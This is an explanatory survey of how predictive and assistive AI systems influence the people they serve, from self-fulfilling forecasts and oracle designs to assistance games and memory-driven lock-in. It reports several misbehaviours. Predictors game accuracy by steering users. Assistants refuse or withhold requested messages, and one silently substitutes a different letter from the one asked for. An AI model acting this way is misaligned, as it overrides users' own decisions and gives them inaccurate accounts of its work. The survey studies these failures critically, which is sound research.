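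Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even when the conditions capture the forecast's whole effect. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well the outcome serves the person who acts on the forecast, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option score higher than a better one. This aligns the forecaster with the user, but the developer has to write down what the user wants. If the forecaster can change what she wants, the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories arises again.

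### A range instead of a number

Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers influence people, since people consult it to be influenced by what it knows. He worries about questions with several answers that would each come true if given, because a capable system could learn to pick whichever one suited it. His oracle uses a fixed rule to find the set of probabilities it reports, so it can't choose between answers.

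For a simple question, the set can be an interval. The oracle reports the smallest interval that contains the person's chance in all of these cases:

- The oracle declines to answer. Heitzig calls this the no-information baseline.
- The person hears the whole interval.
- The person settles on some narrower range, or a single number, within the interval.

Such an interval always exists. The proof uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's, doesn't require people's reactions to be continuous.

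Suppose Maya takes a refusal to answer as a sign that the matter is still open. A refusal then leaves her with a 0.35 chance of finishing, compared with 0.2 if she had never asked. The assistant starts from 0.35 and applies her reaction function repeatedly, which gives 0.41, 0.446, 0.468 and so on, approaching 0.5. The answer is the interval from 0.35 to 0.5.

If she reacts to a range as she would to its midpoint, her chance after hearing this answer is 0.455. If she fixes on any single number in the interval, her chance is between 0.41 and 0.5. The answer is true however she reads it. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the baseline to the fixed point this process reaches, provided two conditions hold. The reaction function must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and the reaction to a range must lie between the lowest and highest reactions to the numbers in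 it.

The method also works for the students who react to a threshold, for whom no single number is true. They would hear "between 0.2 and 0.8", which is correct but not very informative.

A rule that leaves the oracle no choice can still harm people. If the students with the S-shaped curve, whose fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1, have a baseline of 0.4, the rule gives the interval from 0 to 0.4. If they react to its midpoint, their chance falls from 0.4 to about 0.10. Students with a baseline of 0.6 would hear "between 0.6 and 1" and do better than if they had heard nothing.

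Heitzig argues that the other fixed points can be left out because someone who started from the baseline and kept asking would never reach them. He also offers an "even-handed" version that includes every fixed point, but for these students it would give the interval from 0 to 1. The developer, rather than the oracle, has to choose between the two versions, so some discretion remains. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to answers it never gives, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

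### Scoring falsehood alone

The assistant gains by making Maya more predictable only because squared error penalises her unpredictability as well as the falsehood of its predictions. Boeken and colleagues' other remedy is to estimate how false a prediction is and score only that.

Suppose the assistant announces p to n students who all react as Maya does, and a share k of them finish. The penalty is

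(k − p)² − k(1 − k)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in a small group, so that the average penalty is exactly (f(p) − p)². This works with as few as two students. If the assistant tells both that they are certain to finish, the penalty is 1 if both drop out and 0 otherwise. Each has a 0.2 chance of dropping out, so the average penalty is 0.04. If it announces 0.5, the average penalty is 0, so the honest forecast again scores best.

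The method needs at least two people who hear the same forecast and react to it alike, which is a problem for an assistant that tailors its forecasts to each user. It also treats all fixed points as equally good, so it wouldn't help the assistant choose which true forecast to give the students with the S-shaped curve. And it doesn't penalise lies about options that nobody takes.

### Predictors that compete

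Hudson addresses those lies by having two or more predictors answer the same question. Each predictor's reward is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A predictor that steers the hospital towards an easier case raises the other predictors' scores as well as its own, so the gain cancels out.

Suppose one predictor falsely reports a 95% risk of death with extra care, while another honestly reports 20%. The hospital uses the more hopeful forecast for each option, so it gives the care. The first predictor's expected squared error is then larger than the second's by 0.75², or about 0.56, and under zero-sum scoring it loses that amount to the second. Hudson proves that under such scoring, if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the hospital makes its best choice in every equilibrium and every predictor is honest about that choice. Among scoring rules that don't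 favour particular outcomes, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers can't expect such incentives to arise by accident.

The method can also work for fine distinctions, such as the diner's choice of dish. A user could find the best of a thousand options in about ten comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a user tended to choose actions with good forecasts. Ordinary training accounted for how each forecast would affect the user's choice. Predictors trained this way became very accurate about the chosen actions because they steered the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

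The proof assumes that the predictors share the same information, and Hudson suggests that this matters less if they are part of the same model. But the proof also assumes that each predictor treats its rivals' answers as fixed, and copies of one model might not. A copy that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would expect the other copy to give the same answer as itself. It would therefore expect a score of zero whether it lied or told the truth, so zero-sum scoring would give it no reason to prefer either.

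### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

An assistant that earns its reward by pleasing people needs a different remedy, because it can gain by changing what they want. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's *path-specific objective* rewards an agent only for effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the developer assumes that the delicate part develops as it would have if the agent had followed some default behaviour.

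For Maya, the delicate part would be what she wants from the course. The developer would estimate how her aims would develop with a neutral tutor, then score each lesson by the rating she would give it if she had those aims. The assistant would then gain nothing by persuading Maya to care only about the certificate.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if he stayed on the path, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate part without an incentive to cause them.

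"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" gives a general proof that its objective removes the incentive to control the delicate part. It also tests the objective in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the recommender to build loyalty. Readers' interests changed more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

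The simulated readers' interests still changed under every method, because they grew to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influences from many directions. But if the articles that most interest someone also radicalise him, a recommender that only tries to interest him will radicalise him as a side effect.

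Without further assumptions, experiments can't measure how someone's preferences would have developed under the default behaviour beyond a single step. The method also blocks deliberate good influence along with the bad. Diana's personal trainer would judge a nudge to exercise by the preferences that Diana, who is tired, would have without it, so it would not nudge her.

### Blocking optimisation through the predicted effect

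Developers can also use the stop-gradient described by Treutlein and Hudson, which leaves a forecast's effect out of the calculation that adjusts the predictor. If G(p) is again the expected score of an honest forecaster, a small increase in p changes the expected score at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p).

The first term pushes the forecast towards the truth. The second term rewards changing the outcome, and a stop-gradient removes this term. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for squared error and other suitable scoring rules, the first term is zero only at a fixed point.

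Suppose the assistant currently announces 0.6 to students like Maya, whose true chance is then 0.56. Under squared error, the first term is −0.08 and the second is +0.12, so training on the full expression raises the forecast towards 1, while training with a stop-gradient lowers it towards 0.5.

This removes only one way a predictor can learn to steer people. Hudson lists others, such as a model that searches for the best-scoring answer while it runs, or competition between companies that favours the most accurate predictors.

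A stop-gradient may also be a weak remedy for a predictor that already steers people. Hudson trained such predictors further in the same simulation. The stop-gradient, which removes the effect on the user's choice from the training calculation, reduced the steering, but zero-sum competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

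Bengio, Richardson and colleagues apply the same principle to the whole of training in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Their *Scientist AI* is built around a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed set of data. Before training, software labels each record either as a fact, such as a measurement, or as something that someone said. It would label a post claiming that flattery motivates students as something that someone said. The predictor then has to explain why the person said it, and one possible explanation is that it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope that a system trained to explain what people say will not pick up those people's goals by imitating them.

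Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the effects of the predictor's published answers never affect the training signal. Developers may not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happened or what they expect to happen after its release. This rules out population-based training on results from real users, which a stop-gradient alone would allow.

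The formal definition requires that if two futures were equally likely under the system's starting assumptions, swapping them makes no difference to training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this symmetry with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. Within limits, whatever probability a predictor gives for a step to the right becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5, or to −5, and be perfectly accurate throughout. A predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't steer it to either. It could still hold the marker at 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

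The predictor can still foresee its influence. For any number q, it can estimate Maya's chance of finishing if the system announced q. These estimates make up her reaction function. Separate code, called the scaffold, looks for a q that equals her estimated chance of finishing if q is announced, which for Maya is 0.5. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

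When there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If developers count dropping out as a harm, the system will tell students with the S-shaped curve that they are certain to finish, and they will. Heitzig offers his own rule because it doesn't require deciding what counts as harm, but from a baseline of 0.4 it would tell the same students that their chance of finishing is "between 0 and 0.4". The written criteria are clearly better for these students, since they want to finish. Such criteria are harder to defend when people disagree about what counts as harm, or when the company that writes them profits from one of the outcomes.

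### What the safety bound assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with these checks, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

When untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

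They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

But errors often share a cause. A single mistaken assumption that reassurance is harmless could lead a predictor to make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the theorem gives no reason to think that R is small. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Researchers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar errors, but failing to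 find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for its effects, so nothing in training directly pushes it towards dangerous ones. This argument is more convincing for a single training run than for a product that a company updates for years. The company can add observed effects to the data for a later run, as long as it treats them as ordinary observations. But if it keeps whichever designs proved most accurate after release, it is again selecting predictors for their effects, which the rule forbids. Customers could create the same selection by choosing between companies.

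The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, dangers that the data don't reveal, or interactions between several predictors. It also assumes a perfectly trained predictor would be safe behind the same checks. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so it wouldn't cover a single forecast that discouraged Maya. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but doesn't test one.

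The table compares the designs by whether they remove an agent's influence on people, its incentive to use that influence, or its choice among answers that would each come true.

| Design | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | The incentive | Answers influence people who read them, and may then be false |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Much of the influence | An incentive to pick answers that make themselves true |
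| Conditional forecasts | The influence on each forecast's truth, if the conditions capture all of it | An incentive to steer people between options |
| Set-valued answers | The choice | Influence, which can be harmful and depends on the baseline |
| Scoring falsehood alone | The incentive to make people predictable | The choice among true forecasts, and unpunished lies about options not taken |
| Zero-sum competition | The incentive to steer people between options | Dependence on shared information and real rivalry |
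| Path-specific objective | The incentive to change preferences | Side effects on preferences |
| Stop-gradient | The incentive within one step of training | Other selection pressures, and dependence on the starting forecast |
| Scientist AI | The incentive throughout training, and the predictor's choice | A choice made by people through written criteria |

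## How can an agent cooperate with a person who is adapting to it?

A predictor with no stake in the outcome may suit a forecasting service, but a tutor's job is to change what Maya knows and can do. The tutor has to learn what she wants while she learns how it responds to her. Robotics researchers studied this two-way adjustment years before companies released assistants built on language models. Their work includes a basic model of the problem and several experiments with people.

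### A shared goal that only one player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the person's action, b is the robot's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, but the robot starts with only a probability for each value of θ and has to learn the rest from what she does.

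In this game, an assistant would gain nothing by flattering Maya into rating it higher, because its reward depends on θ and her rating is only evidence about θ. But the game assumes that θ never changes. If θ stands for what Maya wanted when she enrolled, the assistant will keep serving that aim after she has given it up, which is another case of reward lock-in.

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older method, infers people's goals by assuming that they act as well as they can and as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, this assumption can fail even when the person is perfectly rational. Suppose a person and a robot make office supplies. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item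 or 50 of each. Her θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she instead makes one of each item, the same robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
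|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. One of each brings a total of 51 for any θ, while two staples bring 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips bring 92θ. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). If she were working alone, one of each would be as good as the alternatives only if θ were exactly 0.5.

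The robot should now infer that a person who makes one of each could have any θ from 0.446 to 0.554. The average is still 0.5, so the robot still makes 50 of each, and neither player has a reason to change. The same act would mean something else under a different convention, such as making one of each for any θ between one third and two thirds. If her θ is 0.4, making one of each brings a total of 51, while making two staples would have brought 55.2.

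Maya's actions are ambiguous in the same way. If she skips easy exercises to get harder ones, an assistant that takes skipping as a sign of dislike will drop the topic.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation where a robot learned which parts of a grid were valuable by watching someone move through it. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When the demonstrator chose a path to teach the robot, it included other good areas too. Across 500 randomly drawn goals, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, and few people know how an assistant learns.

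Even when both players know the rules, finding the best pair of policies is hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn, through repeated interaction, to approach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint policy's reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming a widely held belief about the limits of computation is true. But the guarantee requires the person to follow the prescribed method too, whereas Maya will learn about her assistant in her own way.

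### When the person is still learning what she likes

Maya may not know θ herself. For example, she may not know whether she prefers to learn from videos or from exercises until she has tried both. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this situation. A *bandit* is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the robot picks that option or another one, and the person experiences the payoff. The robot sees her suggestions but never the payoffs.

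Suppose exercises satisfy Maya 70% of the time and videos 50% of the time. She already knows how often videos satisfy her, and she always asks for whatever has worked better so far. Her first exercise has a 30% chance of going badly, and if it does, she will ask only for videos. If the assistant assumes that she knows her own tastes, it will then give her only videos, and she will never get the evidence that would change her mind. If it instead gives her five exercises before it starts following her requests, the chance that most of them go badly is 16%, and with 25 exercises it is below 2%.

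Chan and colleagues proved that an assistant that repeats a learner's most frequent request can get stuck on a worse option. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, they trained assistants for several kinds of learner. One simple learner usually chose the option that had done best so far. An assistant trained to help this learner raised her total reward by 2.1 points, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes lowered it by 4.0. For four of the five kinds of learner, an assistant that made this false assumption was worse than no assistant.

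A person who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. One simulated learner repeated an option after a success and switched after a failure. This strategy works poorly alone, but each choice revealed whether the previous one had succeeded. With a suitable assistant, the learner lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2 points lost by the best unassisted learner.

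All of these learners were simple programs, and their payoffs never changed. If a simulated learner started asking for exercises, it must have discovered something about them. If Maya starts asking for them after 25 compulsory exercises, she may have discovered that she likes them, or the assistant may have made her like them. An assistant that sees only her choices can't tell which happened.

### Cars that nudge and robots that insist

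In most early work on self-driving cars, the car predicted where other drivers would go and kept out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a car that instead planned its movements by predicting how drivers would respond to them. The car assumed that a driver would respond in the way that best served her goals, which it had learned from examples of human driving. It then chose the movements whose predicted responses best served its own goals. It merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to make her use a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first.

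Nobody had programmed these signals, and a user study suggested that they worked on real people. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, an expanded version of the work, added movements that test how attentive or aggressive a driver is, such as inching forward.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) objected that cars planned this way become selfish and cut people off, and proposed adding courtesy to the car's objective. Drivers also adapted when they met a nudging car repeatedly in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022). By the last encounter, online participants chose to pass the car more often than at first, and people in a driving simulator slowed down less for it. Both changes were statistically significant.

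Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, blame the car's fixed model of people, because a driver who yields the first few times may later speed up to stop the car from merging. Their robot estimates a person's current strategy and how its own behaviour will change that strategy. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and with 20 people in simulated traffic, robots using this design kept their influence over people better than those using earlier designs over more than 25 encounters.

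They define influence as a change in the person's strategy that raises the robot's long-term reward, so by that standard a nudge that stops working is a failure. But the drivers were defending themselves when they learned to resist a car that kept taking their space. A better model of how drivers adapt could let the car overcome that defence, so whether such a model is desirable depends on what the car is rewarded for.

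In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) gave a robot a reason to yield to its user. Fifty-one people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Each participant first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. The robot always went to the better bottle in one condition, followed the participant in another, and adapted to the participant in a third.

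The adapting robot estimated each person's *adaptability* α, the probability that the person would switch to the robot's goal after seeing its actions. The robot received a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, with a penalty of 0.32 for each step of disagreement. If the robot insists until its partner gives way, it can expect about 1/α steps of disagreement, for a total penalty of about 0.32/α. The better bottle adds only 1 to the reward, so insisting gives a higher total reward roughly when α is above 0.32. This calculation ignores discounting and the limited length of the task, but it shows why the robot yields to a stubborn partner. Without the penalty for disagreement, the robot would have ignored the joystick.

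Nine of the 16 people with the adapting robot went to the better bottle in their last trial, while only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed goals. People trusted the adapting robot more than the one that always insisted. Trust in the adapting robot didn't differ reliably from trust in the robot that followed, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports a similar pattern when people and robots carried a table together.

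The participants moved towards a goal that the researchers had picked only because the participants hadn't chosen it. The same method would presumably have led people to a worse bottle if its designers had given that bottle the higher reward. The experiment shows that a robot can guide people and keep their trust, but their trust is not evidence that the guidance was good for them.

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) used a robot's influence on people to correct their beliefs about it. The robot sometimes failed on purpose early in a series of tasks, for example by knocking a bin off the table, so that its partner would learn to move the bin next time. Teams did better this way than when the robot assumed that people would copy its plan. A tutor could similarly attempt a problem it tends to get wrong while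 Maya can still check the answer, so that she learns when not to rely on the tutor.

### Assistants that plan with a model of the user

The largest test of an assistance game so far uses the building game Minecraft. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help someone build a house without telling it what the house should look like. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

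AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict what the person will do and which actions will be rewarded, and a separate search procedure to compare plans using those predictions. A simulated person building a house needed 200 actions alone and 158 with the assistant, and the share of the house completed rose from about 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human partner. In one case, the assistant built walls too high, and after the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest.

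The simulated person reacts to what is on the grid and to her own goal, but not to the history of play, so she never loses patience with the assistant, learns its habits or changes her mind about the house. The model also leaves out a part of the original theory, in which the best teacher considers what the robot already believes. Laidlaw and colleagues could score every block during training because they had a collection of finished houses to use as goals, but no such collection exists for what students want from a statistics course.

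Chatbot developers can instead change when they collect a rating. With a *hindsight reward*, they simulate what happens after the user takes the advice, and then ask for a rating. Suppose Maya asks whether she is ready for an exam that she has a 70% chance of failing. On the spot, she would rate "yes" at 9 out of 10 and "not yet" at 5. After the exam, she would rate "yes" at 9 if she had passed and 2 if she had failed, an average of 4.1, so the honest answer, "not yet", would score higher, at 8.

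This method models what Maya does with the advice and how she judges the result. It depends on accurate simulated outcomes. If the simulator wrongly gave her a 90% chance of passing, "yes" would average 8.3 and again score highest. The method also doesn't model changes in what she wants, so it wouldn't protect someone like Bob.

Another option is to score a reply by how well the rest of a simulated conversation goes. Suppose Maya asks about "the regression question" and her worksheet has two. If a useful answer scores 10, guessing which one she means scores 5 on average, because the agent has an even chance of being right. Asking her first scores 9 if the extra question takes off 1 point. The simulation includes her next few messages, which a rating of a single reply misses, but it may predict them badly. Earlier comparisons with real people found that simulated users tend to be too cooperative.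 If a real student would leave half the time instead of answering the agent's question, asking scores only 4.5. The score also leaves out anything that happens after the conversation, such as Maya losing the habit of writing clear questions.

An assistant could also aim to preserve a person's ability to act, without estimating what she wants. *Empowerment* measures how much control her actions give her over what happens next. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between her actions and the resulting state, which is the most an observer could learn about her actions from the result. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits if she can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes, and zero if all her actions lead to the same outcome. An assistant with this objective would have a reason to teach Maya a method that opens up several later topics.

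Empowerment measures a person's options and leaves out her wishes and beliefs. Bob could still do everything he could before his conversion, so his empowerment would not change. An agent that tries to increase a person's empowerment can also work against her firm decision to drop a course, sell a house or end a contract, because she is giving up options on purpose.

### When a remembered user overrides the present one

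An assistant with a long memory can build a better user model, but it may come to rely on that model more than on what the user says. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) uses the term *relational schema lock-in* for cases where an assistant's accumulated understanding of a user overrides her current request without her authorisation. In one public report that Yang collected, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused.

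Yang tested six models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. After ten rounds of discussing the decision, the executive asked for a message that contradicted where the discussion had been heading. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in four of 45. Claude usually withheld it and asked the executive to explain or reconsider. When given the same requests without the earlier discussion, all five models that Yang could still test wrote every message.

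Even when the models complied, they did not always do what the person asked. Of the 197 messages they did write, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only nine of 90 replies carried out that decision. In 36, the model wrote an email saying the plan to go public was only paused or delayed.

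Yang then studied the effect on people in a fictional investment task, where 360 participants worked with a scripted assistant on a letter promoting a startup. After receiving bad news, they decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter.

| The assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote what they asked for | 88% | 0% | 12% |
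| Openly questioned or opposed the decision (range over three versions) | 47–60% | 0% | 40–53% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

Participants saw the whole letter before sending it, yet those who received the substitute thought the assistant was no pushier than one that had obeyed. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that their final intention was to cancel, and 34 said it was to suspend. Those 34 may have been persuaded, or may have adopted the decision because they had just sent the letter. Many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling, since 43% later said they preferred suspension even when the assistant obeyed. The money was also imaginary, which may have made people less careful.

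Treating θ as fixed can produce the same lock-in even when the assistant keeps updating on new evidence. Suppose ten of Maya's messages each suggest, by odds of three to one, that she wants to understand statistics and not just pass. If the assistant starts undecided and treats the messages as independent, it now favours understanding by 3¹⁰ to one, or about 59,000 to one. Maya then says she only wants to pass. Even if the assistant counts that statement as evidence for passing at 100 to one, it still favours understanding by about 590 to one.

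Now suppose the assistant allows a 5% chance that she has changed her mind since the last message. The odds against a change are then only 19 to one before she speaks. After her statement, passing is the more likely aim by about five to one. In a user model that allows for change, a plain instruction can therefore carry much more weight than the entire history. The assistant could still mention her earlier aim once and then help her to pass.

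### What developers' rules ask for

Under Askell and Carlsmith's constitution for Claude, if Claude is reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, that is a warning that something has gone wrong. Claude may let people rely on it when they would endorse that reliance on reflection, and it should respect decisions that are theirs to make. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, forbids an assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts.

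These rules describe intended behaviour, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld most of the messages in Yang's test even though the personnel decision belonged to the executive. It is also hard to tell whether the substituted letter breaks a ban on pursuing one's own agenda, because an assistant that writes such a letter may be acting on its view of what the user really wants. A clearer rule would require an assistant to point out any important difference between what someone asked for and what it produced, as Yang recommends.

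The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response across all of them. Suppose 1,000 students send a project and ask whether it is good enough. For 900 of them it is, and a detailed critique does each 1 unit of harm by causing needless worry. The other 100 have made a serious mistake, and the critique does each of them 20 units of good. Sending everyone the critique does 2,000 units of good and 900 of harm, so it is the better policy even though most students would have been happier with a simple yes.

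This method chooses a policy instead of a single act, and the policy affects who sends the message. Once students learn that the question brings a long critique, those who want reassurance may stop asking it or say outright that they want encouragement. The critique then reaches a different group, and the developer has to redo the calculation. Memory complicates the calculation further, because an assistant that can tell the students apart can answer them differently. That helps when it spares someone needless worry, but the therapy simulation showed that a chatbot can also use this ability to pick out the users who reward bad advice.

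### When is foreseen influence legitimate?

A tutor that foresees its influence has to choose among influences, since even silence would affect Maya. Disclosure is an obvious test of whether an influence is legitimate, but it helps only if the person can refuse without undue burden. The nudging car fails to meet people's expectations even though its influence is entirely open. The driver can see it moving into her lane, but her only choices are to brake, swerve or risk a collision. A person must also notice what she is refusing, and Yang's suspension letter shows that having the full text in front of them wasn't enough for participants to do so.

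Consent deals with some of these cases, but asking for it can itself influence people. When Yang's assistant asked whether participants wanted its view, fewer of them went on to cancel than when it obeyed without asking. The timing of consent also matters, because earlier consent can justify a refusal that would otherwise look like lock-in. One programmer in Yang's collection had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and he was delighted.

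We should judge an assistant's influence by whether the person would still be able and willing to try to reverse it. Reversibility alone is not a good test, though it seems to limit the damage if the assistant is wrong. Maya can't unlearn how to read a graph, but nobody would object to a tutor teaching her that. Bob could in principle give up his conspiracy theories at any time, but he won't, because the influence also removed his wish to do so.

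Later endorsement is the weakest of the four tests when used alone, because successful influence can produce it. Influenced Bob approves of what happened to him, and the 34 people who sent the suspension letter and then said they meant to suspend may approve too. A lack of endorsement doesn't prove much either. A student who gives up a hopeless project after frank criticism may resent the criticism for years, even though it saved her a lot of wasted work.

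Consent given before the influence begins deserves more weight than approval given afterwards, because it is harder for the assistant to manufacture. It can also distinguish Bob from Diana, the tired woman whose personal trainer considered nudging her to exercise. Their numbers were identical, but Diana could have asked for the nudges on a day when she was rested, while natural Bob would never have asked for conspiracy theories.

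Maya could make such an arrangement when she enrols, by telling the assistant to push her whenever she wants to skip the exercises. She would also need a way to cancel it, or the assistant would keep following her earlier wishes after they had changed. If a cancellation took effect at once, she could cancel whenever she was tired, which is when she wanted the push. A day's delay would prevent most cancellations made in a passing mood and still allow the ones she had settled on. It wouldn't protect her from an assistant that had spent the whole term persuading her to cancel.
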